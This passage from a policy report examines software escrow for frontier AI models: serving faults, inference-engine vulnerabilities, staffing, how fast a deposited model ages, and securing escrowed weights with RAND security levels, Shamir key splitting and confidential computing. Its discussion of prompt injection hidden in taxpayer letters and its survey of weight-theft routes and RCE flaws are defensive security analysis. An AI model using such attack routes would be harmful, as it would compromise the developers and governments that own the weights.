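None of these faults was in the weights. Moonshot's engineers helped find the causes and corrected the template, after which vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls. The model still sometimes called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, but vLLM had no equivalent. If Moonshot had closed, the engineer would have had to find the faults alone, without knowing that the label correction or the Enforcer existed. A deposit should therefore include these components as well as the weights and the main engine.

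Moonshot later published a broader set of tests, explaining in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that the weights are open and "the knowledge to run them correctly must be too." The tests cover settings, image handling, long answers and tool calls, and the full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip H20 servers. A government could ask a frontier developer to deposit similar tests with the developer's own scores, which would make the escrow agent's check of the running system much more informative.

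Tests of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, found similar differences. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave the model the same mathematics exam at several hosts. Six of them had a median score of 93.3 percent, Microsoft's Azure had 80 percent and CompactifAI had 36.7 percent. CompactifAI sold heavily compressed models, which probably explains its low score. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for greater reasoning effort. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure then matched the top-scoring hosts.

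Hosts still differed in accuracy more than a year later. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared 15 hosts with a reference copy that the company ran itself. Ten reached at least 97 percent of the reference accuracy, but Together AI reached 81 percent and Google Vertex 78 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes such gaps to how hosts handle tool calls, limits on prompt and answer length, and settings that reduce the model's reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched its reference copy, so large losses are avoidable.

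Hosted versions of the same model vary in more than accuracy. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that hosts of open-weight models in late 2025 charged similar prices but differed more in speed, maximum prompt length and how they reported errors. Other hosts sometimes did better than the developer. For DeepSeek's V3.2, choosing among hosts gave about 90 percent higher average throughput than using DeepSeek's own service.

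A customer using a model through a host may not notice poor quality. The Apertus team measured its model's speed at five hosts in September 2026 but could not easily compare answer quality, because several hosts did not provide the access that most of its tests required. A government running its own copy would have full access and could compare its results with scores recorded while the developer was still in business.

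### Anthropic's serving faults

Developers can also degrade their own models through serving errors. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the company's serving infrastructure.

Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and has to optimize its software separately for each. The first of three faults, introduced on 5 August, sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long prompts. It initially affected less than 1 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change in load balancing it affected 16 percent in the worst hour. The second was a configuration error on TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a hidden bug in the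 TPU compiler that could make the software discard the most likely next token.

The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different chips, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's usual tests had not caught the faults. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations.

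A government running one model on one kind of chip would avoid some of this complexity, but it would have far fewer engineers, and none who had written the software. It would need to know about design choices that are easy to leave out of a deposit. Lockwood, who collects Anthropic's public statements about its systems, notes that the company reserves groups of chips for long prompts and keeps a user's session on the same server to make better use of the cache. During the first fault, keeping sessions on the same server meant that a user sent to the wrong one was likely to stay there.

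### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, has shown that a government can run a closed frontier model on its own computer. On 30 January 2025, the laboratory announced an agreement with OpenAI to install the company's latest reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer built the year before (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). By 28 August, OpenAI's o3 was running there on a classified network for researchers from three national laboratories.

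The laboratory had two advantages that a government might lack after an escrow release. OpenAI and Microsoft were to deploy the model themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. Venado also had suitable chips already. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper Superchips, each of which combines a conventional processor with an AI chip of the same generation as the H100. That is more than four times the 568 chips estimated above for the chat service, but less than a twentieth of the number the agents would require, and Venado is also used for other scientific work.

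The seven months between the two announcements are not a reliable measure of how long the installation took, because Los Alamos was also moving Venado to the classified network during that time and has not said how long each task lasted. A government with an approved network and its own chips might complete an installation faster with the vendor's help. Without that help it could take longer, because its engineers would be learning the serving stack as they installed it.

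The model also changed between the agreement and the installation. Axios reported in January that the companies would deploy o1 or another model in the same series, and by August Los Alamos was running the newer o3. OpenAI's cooperation let the laboratory switch to the newer model before the work was finished, but a beneficiary of an escrow release would have to install whichever version the agent held.

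## Updates, safeguards and staff after the vendor is gone

Suppose the developer has closed, and on 1 January the tax agency has the model released from escrow working on its own servers. Over the next year the agency will have to repair flaws in the serving software, replace the safeguards the developer used to run, and find engineers for both jobs. Meanwhile, other companies will bring out better models.

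### Security flaws in inference software

The servers that run a large model constantly exchange messages. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running AI models, read such messages with pickle, a Python format that can contain commands that run when the message is decoded. The framework also didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could take control of it.

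Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the same flaw appeared in five other products, largely because programmers had copied code between projects. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Two of the six products still lacked a complete fix in November 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs*.

| Product | Who was responsible for the fix | Result |
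|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | The project's maintainers | Made a newer engine the default in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added a check on messages in May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | The project's maintainers | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | Microsoft | No fix |

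An agency that runs an ordinary open-source engine can usually wait for the maintainers' next version or pay a distributor to handle updates. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, for example, is an advisory on a vLLM flaw that affected two Red Hat AI products. When loading certain models, including Kimi K2.5, the products would run custom code bundled with the model even if the customer had forbidden it.

Only the developer of a closed model maintains its private serving stack. If the developer copied its messaging code from vLLM, the deposited stack may contain the flaw that Oligo found, but no public advisory will cover that stack. The deposit should therefore list every open-source component and the origin of any copied code, so that the agency can compare the list with new advisories.

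The agency may also struggle to apply an existing fix. vLLM's maintainers solved their problem by moving users to a different engine. If the developer had built its stack on the old engine, the agency would have to move the model to the new one and repeat its accuracy tests in case the answers had changed.

Sometimes an operator has to fix a flaw before the software's maintainers do. On 8 November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on a server at NEAR AI, a company that hosts open models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. The attacker could also have read requests as the server processed them, including some that customers had sent in a confidential mode. NEAR AI deployed a fix on all its inference servers and reported the flaw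 to the SGLang project. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that NEAR AI had not said whether the project had released a fix. The tax agency would need someone who could write a patch under the same pressure.

Keeping the servers on a separate network reduces the risk. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes another dangerous use of pickle, in software that lets vLLM servers share a cache. No fixed version existed when the security firm JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October, and JFrog advised operators to keep the cache server's port on the local machine or a trusted network. But a separate network doesn't stop an attack through the model's normal interface. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker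 could take over some versions of vLLM by sending the model specially made images. An employee with an account, or someone who had stolen one, could have done this from inside the network.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

The agency's copy includes the model's trained refusals but not the safeguards that ran on the developer's servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once a developer has released the weights. They wrote about public releases, and some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

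| Safeguard | Where it is | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Weights | Test them again after any fine-tuning |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | Weights | Check that search tools don't supply it again |
| Classifiers that screen prompts and answers | Separate models | Obtain them in the deposit, or find and test replacements |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer's logs and staff | Keep logs and assign people to investigate |
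| Account checks and usage limits | The developer's login system | Connect the model to staff accounts and set limits |
| Marks that identify AI-generated content | Often the serving software | Add them again if the agency needs them |

Preventing misuse is easier for a government than for a developer that publishes its weights, because the government knows its users and can discipline them. The tax agency already has staff accounts, so it could probably rebuild the account checks within weeks.

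Classifiers are harder to replace. The agency needs them even if it trusts its staff, because a taxpayer can hide an instruction to the model in a letter. Suppose the agency processes 100,000 letters a day and five of them contain such an attack. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5 percent of ordinary letters will produce about 500 false alarms. The agency has to review them or relax the classifier and risk missing an attack. The developer would have tuned its own classifiers on many customers' traffic, and the agency doesn't have that data. An escrow agreement should therefore include the classifiers and their settings in the deposit, though a developer may resist because these show what it looks for and what it misses.

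### Correcting a new fault

In March a caseworker notices that the model leaves out the appeal deadline in about one in a hundred summaries of bilingual letters. A developer that hosted the model could fix the fault once for all its customers, perhaps after someone else had reported it. The agency now has to find such faults in its own work and fix them itself.

Its engineers should first run the developer's reference tests, because the serving software may be at fault. If the software is working properly, they can change the model's standing instructions the same day. They can also write a small program that finds dates in each letter and flags a summary that omits one. These repairs don't change the weights and are easy to undo.

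If that isn't enough, the agency can fine-tune the model on a few hundred corrected summaries. It would probably train only a small set of adjustments, which takes far less memory than training all the weights. A common method of training all the weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it also stores the corrections it is calculating and running averages of earlier ones. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16,000 GB, or at least 114 H200 chips, although eight can hold it for inference at 8 bits per weight.

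Fine-tuning can cause new faults. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data weakened a model's refusals. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have also failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The agency would therefore have to repeat its safety tests as well as check the deadlines.

The deadline check needs a fairly large sample. If the repaired model still omitted one deadline in a hundred, it would have about a 5 percent chance of summarizing 300 letters without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 correct summaries would be good evidence that the fault had become rarer, provided the agency hadn't used those letters in training. Testing for a fault that affected one letter in a thousand would take about 3,000 letters.

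### The staff a beneficiary needs

The team below is a rough minimum for serving one model to a large government, testing it and making small repairs. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill.

| Role | Main work | People |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engineers | Update the engine and kernels, and keep answers fast | 6 |
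| Hardware and network engineers | Replace failed parts and keep the cluster running | 6 |
| Security engineers | Write patches and investigate intrusions | 5 |
| Evaluators | Test accuracy and refusals after every change | 4 |
| Fine-tuning and data engineers | Prepare examples and train adjustments | 5 |
| Safeguards staff | Tune classifiers and review alerts | 4 |

These thirty people could not train a new frontier model. That would take a much larger organisation, the training materials and far more chips.

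Governments find such people hard to hire, partly because of pay. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while frontier developers often advertise salaries above $300,000, plus shares. The team would cost $12 million a year at $400,000 each, about as much as the chips for the chat service, and a little under $6 million at the federal maximum. That difference is small compared with the cost of hardware for agents, so pay caps are probably a bigger obstacle than the team's total cost.

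The US government's recent record of hiring technologists is uneven. The General Services Administration closed 18F, its team of in-house software specialists, in March 2025. In December the government announced the Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. These recruits could include evaluators and junior engineers, but people who can write kernels for an unfamiliar model are scarce even in the industry. Britain has had some success with a specialised body, the AI Security Institute, which has recruited researchers from leading AI companies, with advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. Such a body could test a released model well, but serving the model to a whole government is a different job.

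Security clearances add months to hiring. US agencies aim to fill a vacancy in about 80 days but often take longer, and a top-secret clearance has recently taken around eight months. If a defence agency advertised its posts on 1 January, many of the new engineers might not be able to use a classified system until the autumn, unless they received interim clearance. Clearances are also normally limited to US citizens, and frontier developers employ many foreign nationals.

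#### Securing the developer's staff

In ordinary escrow, the usual solution is to hire the vendor's former staff, but this may not work for a frontier developer. If one collapsed, its competitors would probably try to hire its best engineers within days. A right to recruit them, like JPMorgan Chase's, would help only if the agency could make a competitive offer.

A developer's promise of six months' support would have suited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it is much weaker in bankruptcy, when a trustee can reject the contract. The agency could instead sign standby contracts with a few named engineers, who would receive a yearly fee and a bonus for working on the model for six months after it is released from escrow. An escrow agent could hold the bonus money in a separate account, where it would be less exposed to the developer's creditors. The developer would also have to agree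 in advance to waive the engineers' duty of confidentiality for this work. Otherwise, they might join the agency and not be allowed to explain the serving stack.

The agency can arrange clearances for the named engineers while the developer is still operating, and have them practise an installation with the agency's staff once a year. An export order could forbid these engineers to help a foreign government, so a foreign beneficiary also needs people who already know the system and whom the order would not cover.

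### AI agents as maintenance engineers

AI agents could do some of this work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Much of the maintenance can also be checked. An agent that rewrites a kernel can compare the new kernel's speed and results with the old one's, and an agent that patches a security flaw can try the known attack again.

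Agents seem less reliable at work that requires deciding what to check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Its verdict on whether AI could automate that work was "not yet", as Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise it in *The Epoch Brief*. The agency would therefore probably have more trouble replacing its four evaluators than its kernel engineers.

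Experts disagree about how well such test results predict real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. This gap is a good reason not to count on an agent to work alone for 27 hours on an unfamiliar serving stack.

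On the other hand, agents already speed up the work of at least one frontier developer considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's agents also work alongside engineers who built the systems. Using agents, the agency might manage with fewer than thirty people, but it would still need some who understood the model well enough to notice a wrong repair.

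The plan is also circular if the agents run on the model that the agency has lost. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, an engineer who relied on it to maintain other systems lost that tool. The released copy could help maintain its own serving stack while running, but not during installation or after a fault had stopped it.

An agent from another developer avoids this problem, but if that developer hosts it, the engineers would be sending the developer a competitor's secret code, which the escrow agreement may well forbid. The safest option is an open-weight model on the agency's own servers, tested on maintenance work before it is needed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products so successful. Such a model may also be able to do much of the agency's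 tax work.

### How quickly a deposit ages

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model was at the frontier when the developer deposited it, and the trend continues, the frontier's horizon will be longer than the deposit's by a factor of

2^(age in months / 3.6)

| Age of the deposited model | How many times longer the frontier's horizon is |
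|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 10 |
| 24 months | 102 |

The tenfold gap after a year depends fairly little on how METR's data are analysed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Changing the doubling time by 10 percent in either direction would put the gap between 8 and 13 times. The horizons themselves are less certain, and one type of error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

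Claude Opus 4.5, a model from a year ago, had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's earlier tasks, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR now reports 27 hours, a little over five times as long, but it has since added new and harder tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a year-old copy would typically be about 14 points behind. That is nearly twice the difference between Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166 in October, and Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November. This gap looks much smaller than METR's because the index doesn't measure task length.

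### When an old model is good enough

Summarising the agency's letters is a fairly stable task. If the model summarises 98 percent of them correctly on 1 January, it should do about as well in December, as long as the letters are similar and the engineers keep the serving software working. The engineers can put new tax rates in the instructions or let the model look them up. Translation, sorting correspondence and searching old records are also fairly stable, and for these tasks a year-old copy may be all a government needs.

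The copy's age matters more when others benefit from newer models. A security team with a year-old copy may face attackers with much better models. Staff who see what newer systems can do elsewhere may also start giving the old copy longer jobs, and it will fail at many of them.

A deposited model also has to compete with models that anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index maintained by Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If developers waited six months before depositing their newest models, a model would be about level with Ergo on this measure, and well behind Kimi, when the agency received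 it.

A fully up-to-date deposit would start ahead of open-weight models, but probably not for long. Four of the major open-weight models that Raschka compares were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out, which suggests that the deposit would lose its lead in roughly two to six months. The lead could last longer for some kinds of work, such as cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a larger gap.

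Open-weight models are also easier to maintain. Many companies run the same files on the same public engines, so one operator can learn from another's repair, and the agency can hire engineers who already know the software. The agency can download a new version while its hosted service is still working and spend months preparing to switch. But it must accept the model's licence and origin, and some governments may rule out Chinese models, which would leave them with the larger gap. Developers may stop publishing their best weights, though copies already downloaded would keep working.

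A deposit still has one advantage that index scores don't measure, because it contains the model the agency already uses. The agency may have spent a year checking how that model drafts legal notices, and a newer model with a higher score would need the same checks before replacing it. The agency could use the released copy to keep sending notices during those checks. To find out how long the switch would take, it could run a sample of its real letters through the best open-weight model every few months and have the same caseworkers grade both models' answers.

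## Keeping an escrowed copy from being stolen or misused

A deposit that helps the tax agency run the model without the developer would also help a thief run it. If the deposit contains the serving stack, tested instructions and the developer's reference scores, it is close to a working product, and the developer's security staff no longer guard it. A government that asks for escrow therefore has to show that its copy will be about as hard to steal as the developer's.

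### Why weights are worth stealing

Stolen frontier model weights would be useful to almost anyone, whereas the stolen source code of an ordinary tax program mainly interests the vendor's competitors. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power for inference, which is fairly cheap. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which would cost $64 an hour at the rate of $2 per GPU per hour used earlier. The safeguards on the developer's servers would not apply to the stolen copy, and the developer could not stop the thief by suspending an account.

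RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy. A developer can therefore protect its own servers well and still have its weights stolen from an escrow agent.

The rest of the deposit is also valuable. In a later report on protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, RAND observes that a company can keep its weights in a few secure places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. A complete deposit gathers much of that code and documentation in one place. The parties could leave the weights with one agent and the training code with another, so that a single theft would not expose everything. The beneficiary would then need both agents to deliver.

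### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A system at any level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
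| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | No direct reading of the weights, and at most 20 people able to copy them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how much data can leave, and about 100 security staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards and eight independent layers of defence |

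RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of detailed requirements, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside one building and with no connection to outside networks. Only tested and signed code could run there, and at least two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone entered. The draft is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

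Current practice appears well below that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to capable governments. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the industry will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Both judgements come from outsiders who want more spending on security, and developers understandably do not publish enough detail for anyone to check them.

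### Whether an escrow agent could match the developer

Escrow can conflict with RAND's security levels, which bar third-party services from accessing the weights at SL3 and bar third parties from ever entering the protected area at SL4. An escrow agent that can read the deposit breaks both rules, though one that holds only encrypted files arguably doesn't, because it can't use them.

RAND expects any supplier that could access sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examines weight security, among other elements, in twelve companies' policies. A developer that has committed to securing its weights would almost certainly undermine that commitment by leaving them with a less secure custodian.

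Few escrow companies could afford the higher security levels. Escode's revenue was £33.2 million in six months, or about £66 million a year. A hundred security specialists at £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year, or 15 percent of that revenue, not including the cost of building a vault. Frontier model developers or, more likely, the governments that wanted the deposits would have to pay.

An escrow agent has a simpler job than a developer, which has to keep its weights available to researchers and to servers that answer millions of requests. The agent can lock its copy in a vault and open the vault a few times a year. RAND considers it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products and standard methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, but a sealed deposit doesn't need an internet connection. A well-funded agent might therefore store the weights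 more securely than the developer does.

The agent's staff and suppliers would still be a weakness, as two incidents in October 2026 suggest. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer pleaded not guilty. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under twelve hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Neither company reported any loss of weights, but an escrow agent would add to these risks because it would be another supplier, with employees the developer did not choose.

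A contractor's access can also let unauthorised people use a model, even if nobody steals its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's access.

Somebody therefore has to inspect the escrow agent. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to enforce security standards on developers, and the same methods could apply to agents. Under the strictest, a government body would inspect sites, attempt break-ins and suspend companies that failed. A milder approach would authorise companies to sell to the federal government after an independent audit. This seems well suited to escrow, since the government is the customer, but Mitch and colleagues warn that demanding requirements could discourage companies from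 taking part. If only two or three agents qualified, a government might reasonably prefer to store the weights itself.

A running copy is much harder to protect than a sealed one. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. It proposes government-owned secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, preceded by small pilot sites that would run models but not train them. A pilot site could host a government's running copy long before the larger centres were ready.

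### Offline storage

The simplest protection is to keep the deposit on drives not connected to any network. A thief then has to enter the building or recruit someone who works there. The drives can fail unnoticed, so the agent should keep at least two sets and check their hashes regularly. Each update also has to arrive by courier, and a full test requires a cluster of chips inside the secure area.

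To release the weights, the agent could copy Kimi K3's 1,561 GB to a new drive in 26 minutes at one gigabyte a second, so approvals and travel would cause most of the delay. But the agent would need an explicit exception to its own security rules, because at SL5, RAND allows no more than 50 GB to leave an isolated network each month. At that rate, K3 would take 31 months. RAND exempts weights that leave inside a special tamperproof device, but knew of none in 2024.

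Limits on output are a more serious problem for a running copy. At SL4, hardware limits the data that can leave the protected area each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent. For a model of K3's size, that is 78 GB. The chat service for one million staff described earlier would generate 20 billion tokens a day, or about 80 GB of text at four bytes per token. It would use up the year's allowance in a day, or in four days if the text were compressed to a quarter of its size.

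RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such caps, and RAND says the right threshold needs more research. A government could raise the cap and rely more on other defences, or let only a few officials use the model. Either way, the design that best protects a government against an interruption is also the hardest to protect against theft.

### Encryption with a separate key

As with the government vault described earlier, the developer can encrypt the weights and give the key to someone other than the escrow agent, such as a court or a central bank. A thief would then have to steal from both the agent and the keyholder.

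But the key is far easier to smuggle out than the weights. A common type of key is 256 bits long, or 64 characters when written out. An employee could copy it onto a slip of paper, and a cap on network traffic would not stop a file that small. Changing the key later does not help if a thief has already copied the files encrypted with the old one. The thief can wait for the old key to leak, although the model may be badly out of date by then.

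Encryption also makes verification harder, because the agent can't run a model it can't decrypt. The developer could load the model in a secure room, let the agent test it, and then encrypt the same files while the agent watches. The agent would record the hash of the encrypted files and could use it later to confirm that nobody had changed them. The parties would have to repeat this for every update.

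Losing the key is the worst failure. RAND's SL5 requires an "irrecoverable key policy", under which a lost key cannot be recovered and the data are lost with it. A developer with other copies of its weights can accept that risk, but a beneficiary whose vendor has closed may have no other copy.

### Splitting the key among several holders

Splitting the key into shares can reduce the risks of theft and loss. In a three-of-five scheme, five holders each receive one share, and any three can restore the key. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes the key in a curve.

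Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer picks two random numbers, say 17 and 8, and calculates

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 8x²

for x = 1 to 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The five holders receive 67, 11, 68, 44 and 36. The developer then destroys the formula.

Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. For the first three holders, the calculation is

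(3 × 67) − (3 × 11) + 68 = 236

and the remainder after dividing 236 by 97 is 42. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend on which holders take part. Two holders learn nothing, because for each of the 97 possible keys there is exactly one curve that passes through both of their points. A real scheme works the same way with numbers of about 78 digits.

Requiring more shares lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk of loss. The table assumes that each holder has a 90 percent chance of responding in time, that a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing any given share during the life of the deposit, and that these events are independent.

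| Shares needed, out of five | Chance of a timely release | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five key shares looks like a sensible compromise. The scheme still works if one holder has lost a share and another refuses to cooperate, but it fails if a third is unreachable. The holders should therefore prove every year that they still have their shares, so that if one is missing, the developer can encrypt the deposit with a new key while the company is still in business.

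Any three of the five holders can open the deposit or block its release, and in practice their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If three are American, a single export order could stop a release to a foreign government. If three are ministries of the beneficiary government, that government can open the deposit whenever it likes. No government should therefore control more than two holders. The developer should probably not hold a share, because if it went bankrupt, its trustee might refuse to use the share without payment.

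A contract can require holders to appoint deputies and to act within, say, two days of a valid release decision, but a holder might still not comply, and suing one could take months. The holders also have to agree on what counts as a valid decision. If each insists on judging the release condition independently, the beneficiary has to argue its case to five holders instead of one arbitrator.

When the holders combine their shares, the full key exists briefly, and a thief might wait until then to steal it. The holders should therefore combine the shares inside a secure device that decrypts the weights without displaying the key. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend split-knowledge methods for sensitive operations, so that no single employee can move weights or use the keys that protect them.

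### Hardware that runs weights without exposing them

Splitting the key protects the weights only until the beneficiary decrypts them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read. Before anyone sends the key, the chip proves that it is genuine and is running approved software. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip of its kind to offer confidential computing.

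Current chips offer incomplete protection. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial products are still not designed to resist such attacks, and that memory protection on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor. Physical attacks are a serious risk in escrow because a beneficiary that runs the model owns the building and can take the chips apart.

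*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that current hardware can already protect weights without specially designed chips. It cites a system that keeps a company's model in a sealed area of a user's device while the model trains a smaller one. That may well be enough against a curious customer, but a government with its own chip laboratory is a much stronger opponent.

Protected hardware also makes repairs difficult. If the chips run only software that the developer has signed, nobody can install an urgent security patch after the developer has closed. If the government receives the signing key, it can sign a program that copies the weights out. The parties could split the key among the same five holders, but then three of them would have to approve any patch, even while an attacker was inside the system.

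Other ways to protect weights from the people running them have different costs:

- Cryptographic methods can run a model without revealing either the weights or the prompts, but they are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, point out.
- A developer can publish a disguised version of the weights that runs more slowly. Yang and colleagues recovered the original weights from one such scheme, TaylorMLP.
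- A developer can tie a model to particular hardware. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, did this with little loss of speed, for example by making the model depend on how many clock cycles a chip takes for certain calculations. They aim to make a stolen copy inconvenient to use, not impossible. A beneficiary that could only get a different chip in a crisis would have the same difficulty as the thief.
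- A manufacturer can build the weights permanently into a chip, as the company Taalas does. Nobody can copy such a model over a network, but the built-in weights are fixed, so replacing them with a newer version requires new chips.

For now, protected hardware is a useful extra barrier against outsiders and dishonest staff, but a developer would be unwise to assume it would stop a beneficiary government from extracting the weights.

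### Model locking

Some researchers want to build a similar lock into the chips that train models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for pausing dangerous AI development, describes a secure processor beside each chip that would encrypt any weights leaving the chip. The developer could train and test its model, but could not deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body supplied the key. The body could require several parties to approve each release. The paper estimates that the design needs one to five more years of research.

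Escrow could use many of the same mechanisms as model locking, but the two need opposite defaults when something goes wrong. If the oversight body loses its key or cannot agree, a locked model stays locked, which is acceptable to people who mainly fear a dangerous deployment. An escrow beneficiary, who may have lost an essential service, needs the model to become available. A government that adopted a locking system for safety reasons would have to add backup keys and deadlines before relying on it for continuity of service.

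The lock also does little to prevent misuse by people authorised to use the model. The proposal acknowledges that the lock does not stop a developer from misusing its own model internally. It would not stop misuse by a beneficiary that had properly obtained the key either.

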